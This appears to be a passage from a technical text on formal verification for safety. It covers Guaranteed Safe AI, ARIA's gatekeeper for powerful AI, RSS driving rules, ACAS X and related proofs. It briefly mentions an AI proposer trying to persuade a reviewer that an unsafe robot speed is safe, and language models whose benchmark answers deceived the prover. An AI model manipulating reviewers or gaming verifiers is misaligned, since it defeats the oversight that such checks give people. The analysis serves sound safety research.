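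Finally, checking has to fit the time available. A proposer may spend days looking for a proof of an update, but a moving robot has a fraction of a second to choose its next action, so anything that takes longer has to happen in advance.

| Decision | Requirement | Model | If not accepted | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a new route planner | Precise | Testable on a track | Keep the old version | Hours |
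| Make the next movement | Precise for speed and distance, unclear for "yield" | Testable for brakes, less so for people | Stop, if the place is safe | A fraction of a second |
| Extend the robot's zone | Unclear until someone has studied the new streets | Untested there | Keep the old zone | Weeks |
| Send a chatbot's medical advice | No precise definition of "harmless" | None of the user's life | Decline to answer | Seconds |

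The decision in the first row meets all the conditions. The second can meet them for part of the decision, but a person should decide on the zone extension. The last is much harder, though some researchers want to extend the method that far.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the method to AI systems in general. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, such as a proof certificate or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

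The world model is the main addition to Necula and Lee's scheme. Their policy covered only what code did inside a computer, but to prove that an action will not injure anyone, a verifier needs a description of what happens after the command leaves the computer.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part. Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. The robot's two requirements would be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and level 9 gives a proven limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee.

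One proposal for driverless cars uses a ranked set of driving rules as the specification, and a set of scenarios, with models of other road users and the weather, as the world model. Monitors in the car would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup system would take over, with a smaller set of rules and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The backup is necessary because switching off a moving car's controller is dangerous.

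A guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The value of ε has to come from measurement. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the hour is about 96 per cent. If ε is one in ten thousand, it falls below 3 per cent. The robot may do much better, because an error in the model need not lead to harm, but the proof no longer offers much assurance.

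Some proponents of proof-based assurance answer critics who doubt that anyone can model the world well enough by pointing out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is a good answer. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world it operates in must be predictable enough to model. That argument applies only to deliberate harm, since a robot can knock someone over without predicting anything.

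### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, set out to build such a system. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) laid out the £59 million programme. It centred on a "gatekeeper" that would stand between a powerful AI system and the world and let through only what it could verify. AI models would help experts write the mathematical model and the safety criteria, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. People would audit the models, and a formally verified proof checker would examine the certificates.

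The programme had three parts: tools, machine learning and applications. The applications were to include a working system in a physical setting such as an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the second phase of the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected no team, because he now expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the work went to tools. ARIA then cancelled the second round of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. First-round projects continue to their planned end, according to the programme's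 web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The agency had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than open access through a chat window, but it concluded that developers were already making high-risk AI openly available.

Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the changes: AI had advanced faster than the original plan assumed, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and to build tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. Control of physical systems remains a later goal.

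Neither reason is evidence that proofs about physical machines don't work. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, and without the second round it is less likely to show a gatekeeper controlling real equipment. Anyone who wants to use the method for robots will have to argue from smaller examples.

Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine those most carefully. The robot's speed increase is a small example, since a person still had to decide on it even though its proof was correct.

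### The dispute over modelling the physical world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of anything physical. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not guarantee a successful landing, or even rule out a failure caused by a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

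He adds that a detailed model would need detailed data about the starting conditions, but such data are often unavailable. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann (2025), writing before she became ARIA's programme director, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact value. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it includes everything the real system can do, and usually more. A model for the robot might assume the weakest braking measured on any permitted surface and allow a pedestrian to move in any direction up to a certain speed, without representing how the pedestrian decides where to go.

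Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the Guaranteed Safe AI paper took shape. In a comment under Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be useful. His concern is valid, because if the model allows pedestrians to do anything at all, a robot is provably safe only if it never moves.

Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, offers a way to make this failure visible. A specification should include a set of behaviours the system must be capable of, L_min, as well as the set it is permitted, L_max. The behaviours of the actual system then have to lie between them:

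L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

A robot that never moves satisfies the second condition but fails the first. For a slow robot with a short stopping distance, cautious assumptions may leave enough room to make deliveries. A car on a motorway has much less room if it must assume the worst of every nearby driver. Developers can measure the difference by counting how often the machine stops unnecessarily.

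Hatfield-Dodds also objected that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed the guarantee. This seems mistaken, because the guarantee is conditional. A proof that assumes a certain grip on the pavement doesn't cover ice, so something has to detect the ice. Monitoring also weakens Dickson's complaint that any guarantee would cover only short periods. Ammann points out that if a backup controller is ready, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the machine over the next few steps.

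Dickson's remaining objection to proofs about physical machines is harder to dismiss. Even a correct proof doesn't show that the machine in front of someone is the one it describes. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. This can establish which software a robot is running, but it wouldn't reveal that a mechanic had fitted larger wheels. A city with 25 robots can have someone inspect them, but a person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't arrange an inspection.

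The two sides disagree most about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example of an AI system that verifies whether the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson replied that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would mean simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared the necessary advance to a thousand years of microbiology.

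As a cautious shortcut, Ammann proposed checking whether any protein the virus makes could get it into a human cell. She acknowledged that this would also block some useful gene therapies and that the wider defence system she had in mind was beyond current capabilities. In the same discussion, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, described a much simpler scheme in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the synthesis machine would refuse all others. His version meets the conditions for handing a decision over, because experts decide the biological question and the checker only enforces their list. It also falls well short of what was promised in the paper's example, so Dickson was attacking a position that someone had actually held.

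Dickson is right that a proof never applies directly to the physical world, but for narrow machines this doesn't rule out delegating a decision such as the planner update to a proof checker. The model of such a machine needs only a few measurable quantities, which people can keep testing. Dickson expects proofs about approximate models to make driverless cars and drones safer, but he objects to calling the result a guarantee that they will never crash.

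His objections mostly hold for general AI. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or for chatbots, since language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives an example from software. A developer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server would require a description of every server it might reach.

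Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* and argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. Omohundro's partial answer to such arguments is that engineers only have to verify the systems they design for verification, not every possible system. That helps a robot maker, who can put a simple limiter in front of a complicated planner, but it helps much less when a product is valuable because it can do almost anything.

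Better AI may change some of these limits. Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs but doubted that it would soon help with models and specifications. How quickly the method can spread from cybersecurity to other fields is still an open question in Ammann's 2026 thesis.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method works, and advanced general AI when asked why it matters. The complaint is fair, but a general AI system can still be the proposer. It could write the robot's new route planner, and the checker would treat the code like any other submission. The proof would cover the planner but not the AI system's other actions, such as any attempt to persuade a reviewer that 3 metres per second is safe.

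## Writing the safety requirement as a provable statement

The checker for the delivery robot's updates compares every proof with a specification that people stored beforehand, so a mistake in that specification affects every decision the checker makes. Somebody has to translate a permit condition such as "always yield to pedestrians" into a statement about things a machine can measure, and the translation can lose part of the meaning.

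### From a hazard to a condition

Engineers start with a hazard analysis. In one common method, which Nancy Leveson developed, they go through the machine's commands and ask what could happen if the machine gives each one when it shouldn't, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon. If the robot gives its brake command too late, for example, the hazard is that it is moving towards a pedestrian and can no longer stop in time.

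The engineers have to define "in time" as a number. They might use the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest person in its path, since its sensors can estimate both. Whether that person has noticed the robot also matters, but the robot can't measure this reliably, so the engineers leave it out.

The statement also needs assumptions about the robot and other people. Suppose the robot responds within 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared or more, and nobody walks towards it faster than 1.5 metres per second. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot covers at most 0.6 metres before it brakes and 1 metre while braking. This takes at most 1.3 seconds, in which a pedestrian can cover 1.95 metres. The robot therefore needs a gap of 3.55 metres. At half a metre per second it needs only about 1 metre, so it can still move slowly through a crowd.

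The robot must brake or stand still whenever the gap to a pedestrian is smaller than its speed requires. An engineer can then prove that the robot never touches a pedestrian while the robot is moving. The claim has to be limited to a moving robot because anyone can walk into a parked one. The proof doesn't cover a running child or someone who steps out of a doorway 1 metre ahead. To cover these cases, engineers can assume faster pedestrians, which makes the robot slower everywhere, or write a separate speed rule for doorways.

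*Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, observes that writing requirements this precisely often exposes ambiguities and conflicts in the informal version before anyone builds anything.

### A sentence in temporal logic

Many requirements concern order and timing. Engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Take the sentence "If someone blocks the robot's path, it waits until the path is clear." A first translation is:

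```
G ( blocked → ( still U clear ) )
```

G means "at all times", the arrow means "if … then", and U means "until". "Blocked" means a person is in the path and less than 3.55 metres away, "clear" means not blocked, and "still" means the speed is zero.

This version has two faults. It requires the robot to be still at the very moment someone blocks the path, which no brakes can achieve. And U includes a promise that the path will eventually clear. If a polite pedestrian stops to let the robot go first, the requirement fails although the robot did nothing wrong. A weaker "until", written W, drops the promise:

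```
G ( blocked → F≤1.3 ( still W clear ) )
```

F≤1.3 means "at some point within 1.3 seconds". The robot now has time to brake, and then it must stay still for as long as the path isn't clear. But if the pedestrian is also waiting for the robot to move, both can wait indefinitely without breaking the rule, a case the English sentence didn't cover. If the city doesn't want that, it needs a second requirement, perhaps that the robot backs away after 20 seconds.

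### The following-distance rule

For cars, the best-known requirement of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted an alternative to counting test miles. They estimated that showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take 30 billion miles, and said that changing one line of code would mean starting again.

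They also ruled out promising no accidents, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them steers into it. They aim instead for the car never to cause an accident. This is how they interpret the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They divide this duty into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

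The first rule leads to a formula for the smallest safe gap, d, between two cars travelling in the same direction:

```
d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)
    (or zero if this is negative)
```

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking.
- a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time.
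- b_min is the least braking the rear car applies afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking the rule expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8 metres per second squared:

```
d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres
```

The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and about 55 metres while braking, while the front car stops in 25. The result, about 40.4 metres, is close to the two-second gap that many drivers learn. It depends heavily on the values chosen:

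| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

A higher b_max protects against more drivers but lengthens the gap. In the extreme case, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic. They want regulation to set reasonable values. A proof can show that the distance is right for those values, but people still have to decide how hard a front car may reasonably brake.

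### What the proof depends on

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response". Within ρ seconds, it starts braking at b_min or harder, and it continues until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, stresses that the car can check the condition using only present speeds and positions, even though the condition guarantees future safety.

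The proof covers the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates for the whole response time while the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows. Because b_max is larger than b_min, the front car becomes the slower one once the speeds are equal, and the gap then shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end. The formula ensures that it is positive at both moments, so the cars never touch.

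In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked this result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion. They also proved that any smaller starting distance allows a crash, so the formula requires no more distance than necessary under its assumptions. They did the same for cars driving towards each other, but left sideways movement for later work.

The result assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention in the proof but not in the statement of the result. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study funded by Intel, found that without this assumption the formula can give too short a distance. If the braking values in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at 4, the formula gives zero and the cars may drive bumper to bumper.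 But the rear car may still accelerate for half a second while the front car is already braking, so it needs about 1.9 metres to avoid a collision, according to the corrected formula that Koopman and colleagues derived. The original formula misses this collision because it checks only that the rear car's final stopping point is behind the front car's, not whether the cars collide before they stop.

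A robotaxi with good brakes behind a loaded lorry could be in this position. Strauss and Mitsch list the assumption among the starting conditions of their model, where a reviewer can see it.

Engineers also define b_min differently. Hasuo defines it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, while Koopman and colleagues define it as the least the car's brakes can deliver. On a dry road, 4 metres per second squared may satisfy both definitions, but on ice the car may be unable to brake that hard, in which case the figure would satisfy only Hasuo's.

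### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that speeds and positions are known. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the first rule is not guaranteed to hold if the sensors miss the car ahead.

RSS also deals with blame, which is different from harm. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the rear car can follow every rule and still crash. Hasuo considers the clear boundary an advantage, because uncertainty about liability discourages manufacturers. Clear liability is a reasonable aim for a court or an insurer, but the official who signs a permit also has to care about people hurt in crashes that were somebody else's fault, and a proof of compliance with RSS doesn't show how many there will be. Even the blame can be uncertain. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*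 (2026) includes simulated crashes for which RSS and two other reference models assign responsibility differently.

Rules can also conflict. A car required to speed up when another approaches fast from behind might have to accelerate and brake at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided this conflict by leaving out that requirement. Under their definition, each nearby car only sets an upper limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. For conflicts with traffic law, Mobileye's web page *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives priority to avoiding a crash, so a car may cross a lane line to avoid one if this doesn't cause another. This doesn't settle what the car should do when every available move hits someone.

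Other critics find the rule too strict. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that steering can sometimes prevent a collision when braking alone can't. A car that follows the braking formula may therefore keep a longer distance than it needs.

### Later formal versions

A car that only avoids collisions may never reach its destination. In *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) added goals to the RSS rules. Their main example is a car that has to cross to the shoulder of a road and stop at a particular place. They divide the journey into manoeuvres and work backwards from the last one to determine what must be true before each begins.

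Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, made the assumptions about other drivers part of the statement:

```
A : [P] α [Q] : G
```

If P is true at the start and A stays true throughout, the manoeuvre α ends with Q true, and G stays true throughout. In the example, A means that the other cars keep a constant speed, Q means that the car has stopped at the right place, and G means that it hasn't hit anyone. If another driver changes speed, A fails, and the car is no longer guaranteed to reach the stopping place. It then falls back on the ordinary following-distance rule, which needs weaker assumptions.

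*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) covers response times that change during the journey. A car may let a remote server plan its route through traffic, but the wireless link adds delay. The paper introduces a "guarded" state for gaps too short for the server's response time but long enough for the car to switch to its own planner.

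Each rule covers one kind of situation, and Hasuo acknowledges that the number of situations is huge. He argues that the work is still worthwhile because a proved rule can be used for decades. The proof does remain valid, but people can apply a correct rule where its assumptions don't hold, as in the case of the rear car with better brakes.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*.

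The aircraft's software allowed reverse thrust only when the weight of the aircraft had compressed both main landing-gear legs. This was meant to prevent a reverser from deploying in flight, as happened in 1991 on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, killing all 223 people on board. The spoilers, panels on the wings that push the aircraft down onto its wheels, could deploy only if both legs were compressed or the wheels were turning fast.

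At Warsaw, the aircraft touched down on its right wheels first, on a very wet runway, and its left landing gear touched down about nine seconds later. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* records that too little runway remained when the braking systems began to work.

The software met its requirement. A proof that it never allowed reverse thrust without both legs compressed would have succeeded, and so would the DO-178C tests that check each condition separately. The designers' mistake was to use the compression of both legs as the measure of whether the aircraft was on the ground. The rule also covered the hazard of braking in the air but not that of failing to brake on the ground. In Gopinath's terms, it limited what the system was permitted to do but didn't specify what the system had to be capable of.

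The requirement was only part of the cause, since the investigators also criticised the crew's decisions. But The Independent reported at the time that many airliners, not only those from Airbus, used the same braking system.

### Testing a specification

Review is the usual way to find such mistakes, and it works better when the reviewer has to rewrite the text. After the accident, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University translated the A320 crew manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation. This helped him find ambiguities and gaps, but a reviewer still has to think of the unusual landing.

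Tools can search for counterexamples. Strauss and Mitsch turn their model into a monitor that raises an alarm when a simulated car breaks the rules. If the cars collide without an alarm, the rules are wrong, and the events before the crash help show why. This method finds only situations that the simulation can produce.

Another method is to break the program on purpose and check whether it still meets the specification. If it does, the specification is too weak. For example, a speed limiter that always returns zero meets the requirement never to exceed 10 miles per hour.

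Finally, engineers check that a specification isn't trivially satisfied. Suppose someone writing the following-distance rule subtracts the positions in the wrong order. The proof then assumes that the rear car is both behind the front car and at least 40 metres ahead of it. This is impossible, so any conclusion follows, and the proof succeeds without showing that the system is safe. Engineers can test for this by using the tool to try to prove something false, such as 0 = 1, from the same assumptions. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

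| Method | What it can find | Result for the Warsaw rule |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Ambiguous words, forgotten situations | Finds the mistake if someone thinks of a landing on one leg |
| Counterexamples | Runs that obey the rule and end badly | Finds it if the simulation includes such landings |
| Deliberate faults | Rules that broken programs also meet | Shows that software which never allows reverse thrust would pass |
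| Triviality check | Assumptions that can't all be true | Finds nothing, because the rule isn't trivial |

### Specifications written by language models

Writing specifications takes experts a long time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, gave six models 164 small programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark. For each task, the models received a description and a working program, and had to write a specification for the proof assistant Rocq. The specification then had to accept an average of about 756 correct examples per task and reject ten wrong results from deliberately altered programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs for these checks.

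| Model | Valid Rocq | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.76% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 14.63% | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.51% | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93% | 1.22% |

These scores understate the quality of the specifications. When Yang and colleagues ran specifications written by human experts through the checks on correct examples, only 30.49 per cent passed, because Gemini often failed to find a proof. Gemini's own specifications passed at a similar rate. All six models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at formal proof.

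Every specification that accepted all the correct examples also passed the check with deliberate faults. This is encouraging, but the check was lenient because the researchers didn't require a proof when Gemini judged that a specification rejected a wrong result.

*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 open-source models could take a C program and a property to prove, and add the statements that a verification tool needs to complete the proof. The benchmark has 630 programs, 360 of them newly collected so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. Measured accuracy fell by about 20 per cent once the researchers excluded answers that deceived the prover or ignored the surrounding code. On average, models succeeded twice as often with five tries as with one. The most common errors were in loop invariants, statements that must remain true each time a program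 repeats a step.

A wrong loop invariant does little harm because the proof fails and the model can try again, but a wrong requirement or assumption is more dangerous because the proof may still succeed. Neither benchmark tests the hardest part of writing a safety requirement, which is defining terms such as "yield." The models started from a working program or a stated property, but nobody can give them a correct program for yielding to pedestrians from which to derive that definition.

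## Modelling the machine and its surroundings

The delivery robot's 3.55-metre gap depends on its top speed, response time and braking, and on a pedestrian's walking speed. A proof also needs rules for how the robot and the pedestrian move.

### Motion and decisions in one model

A robot's program makes decisions at separate moments, perhaps ten times a second, and the robot keeps moving in between. A model of the program alone can show that it sends a brake command, but not that the robot stops in time. A hybrid system models both the program and the motion by combining program steps, which change values instantly, with differential equations, which give the rate at which quantities such as position and speed change.

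Take a robot driving towards a wall, where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed in metres per second:

```
repeat:
    choose one:
        keep the speed    (only if v² ≤ 4·(d − 0.1·v))
        brake at 2 m/s²
    then, for up to 0.1 seconds:
        d falls at the rate v
        v stays the same, or falls at 2 m/s² until it reaches zero
```

This model has infinitely many runs, so nobody can check them one at a time. Engineers look instead for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true through every round. The statement they care about, that d is never negative, doesn't work by itself. A robot 1 centimetre from the wall at full speed satisfies it and is about to break it. They need a stronger statement, that the robot still has room to stop. Braking at 2 metres per second squared from speed v takes v²/4 metres, so the invariant is:

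```
v² ≤ 4·d
```

The proof has three parts:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because the model assumes that the robot begins with enough room.
2. Each round keeps it true. While the robot brakes, v² and 4·d both fall at the rate 4·v, so the inequality survives. If the robot keeps its speed, d shrinks by at most 0.1·v, and the program has already checked that enough room will remain.
3. The invariant rules out a collision. Since v² is never negative, d can't be negative either.

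If one round preserves the invariant, any number of rounds will too. At 2 metres per second, the robot may keep its speed only while the wall is at least 1.2 metres away. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can check proofs of this kind for much larger models, but a person often has to find the invariant.

### Worst cases, probabilities and bounds

Farrell and colleagues list modelling an unpredictable environment among the main challenges in verifying autonomous systems. Engineers commonly describe such an environment in one of three ways.

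A worst-case model gives each uncertain quantity a range and lets it take any value in that range at any moment. The proof then covers every combination of values, without anyone having to estimate how likely each one is. The drawback is that the machine has to act as if the worst were about to happen. Someone also has to choose the ranges, and *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that reasonable ones depend on how people drive locally.

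A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each event, and a tool uses these to calculate the chance of a collision. This is closer to what an official wants to know, since no street is free of risk. But the result is only as good as the estimates, and it's easy to misjudge how the events depend on each other. Suppose the robot's camera misses one pedestrian in a thousand and its brakes are weak at one stop in a thousand. If these faults are independent, they coincide about once in a million encounters, but if heavy rain causes both, they may coincide nearly once in a thousand.

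A bounded model limits the size of the problem, for example to three obstacles and 50 steps, and a solver automatically searches every case within those limits. The result does not cover cases with more obstacles or more steps.

| Model | What a proof can certify | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | No collision while every quantity stays in its range | Expert effort, and a more cautious machine | A quantity leaves its range |
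| Probabilistic | The chance of a collision is below a stated figure | Data on how often things happen | Wrong estimates, or faults with a shared cause |
| Bounded | No violation in any situation within the limits | Computing time, which can grow steeply with the limits | A situation just outside the limits |

Complexity can also limit a worst-case analysis. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, researchers tried to calculate every state a small gliding drone could reach, but the system's complexity limited how far they could take the calculation.

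### Safe regions for ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. ACAS X gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

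The advice comes from a very large table of scores. The designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft climb, descend and turn, then used a computer to work out which advice had the best expected result in each situation. The scoring penalised near collisions heavily and disturbing the pilot slightly. The design therefore allows some risk to reduce the number of alarms. Other researchers later trained neural networks to replace such tables.

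Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, built a separate, worst-case model to check the table, with funding from the FAA. Their main assumptions were:

- Both aircraft keep a constant horizontal speed and direction, and the other aircraft (the intruder) also climbs or descends at a constant rate.
- The pilot starts to follow the advice within 5 seconds, or 3 seconds if it strengthens earlier advice.
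- The pilot then changes vertical speed with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or a third for strengthened advice.
- The system knows the position and speed of both aircraft exactly.

For each piece of advice, the researchers worked out a safe region, the set of positions where an intruder cannot come too close if the pilot obeys. If the advice is "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" and the pilot reacts at once, the slowest permitted climb is to accelerate as gently as the model allows until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute, and then hold that rate. Every other permitted path lies on or above this one. An intruder is therefore safe if, at every moment, it is more than 500 feet to the side of this path or more than 100 feet below it. To allow for a slower pilot, the researchers added a delay during which the aircraft may accelerate up or down.

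The researchers proved with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that if every piece of advice respects its safe region, no run of the model contains a near collision. The proof holds even if the pilot climbs faster than the advice requires and the system changes its advice any number of times. The researchers wrote each region as two formulas and proved them equivalent. One refers to all future times, which makes the proof easier, and the other needs only the current positions and speeds, which makes it easy to calculate. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this pair as a test case for transferring a finished proof from one version of a model to another.

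The second formula made it possible to check the real table. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used it to check about 648 billion points of the table, which took ten 48-core computers roughly eight days. A point counted as a counterexample if the table's advice lay outside its safe region and some other advice would have been safe.

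With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the 2015 study found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of the points. The other 97.7 per cent include points where no available advice met the condition, so not all of them were safe. The percentage also depends on which points are counted. According to the 2016 paper, this check applies only to the roughly 196 billion points where the system had not yet given any advice. The paper's own counts, between 14.8 and 15.5 billion, are nearly 8 per cent of those.

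In one counterexample, the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending, while the pilot with ACAS X is climbing. If both continued, they would cross altitudes well before they met. But the table's advisory is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder is 67 feet away vertically. The development team traced the problem largely to how the table estimated horizontal timing, and began to improve it. The team had already found a similar case in the 2016 paper by simulation.

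Most of the counterexamples were less serious, because the system could still correct its advice later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined larger regions that allow for one later correction. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. These are close to points of no return. In one, both aircraft are descending and the table advises the pilot to keep descending. No later advice can then prevent a near collision, although an immediate instruction to climb would have done so.

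The researchers call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. In flight, ACAS X interpolates its scores between neighbouring points of the table, and the proof doesn't cover the interpolated values. The comparison also left out the adjustments that the system makes for nearby ground or for other aircraft with ACAS X. Within these limits, the safe regions have a practical advantage over an analysis of the designers' own probabilistic model, which has to be repeated for every new version of the table. The regions can be reused because they depend only on how aircraft and pilots behave.

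Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later relaxed the most restrictive assumption by letting both aircraft in their models make their own decisions and change velocity during the encounter. They proved that, under certain conditions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, although a particular system may not choose it. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* presents a method intended to generate safe regions automatically for an object with straight edges on a known path, which would save experts some work.

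### Drone missions in many environments at once

A drone's mission plan may work in one landscape and fail in another. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), Ain, Kole and colleagues treated the landscape as an unknown, keeping the mission policy fixed and using an SMT solver to select the surroundings.

The model describes a single drone that takes off, flies through several stages and lands. The drone moves in steps through a three-dimensional space and uses up its battery as it goes. An extra emergency state represents a drone that can no longer recover safely. The model bounds the size of the space, the permitted altitudes, and the number of obstacles and no-fly zones.

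The solver searches for a permitted landscape and a flight through it that violates the mission's requirements. If it finds them, the engineer receives both. The landscape might, for example, contain obstacles that force a detour too long for the battery. If the solver reports that no such pair exists, the mission succeeds in every permitted landscape.

Testing can't provide a formal proof of safety. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a testing method for drones in which ten numbers define a pair of obstacles. The method generates obstacle arrangements at random, uses a trained model to predict how close the drone will come to an obstacle, and keeps the arrangements with the smallest predicted distance. After 100 rounds, it also starts to favour variety so that the final tests aren't all alike.

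The solver's answer is stronger, but it applies to a much simpler drone. Ain and colleagues model the mission as a sequence of steps and leave out the details of how an autopilot holds its course. An official relying on the result would need separate evidence that the real drone flies the modelled route closely enough, and that the site has no more obstacles than the bounds allow.

### What a false number does

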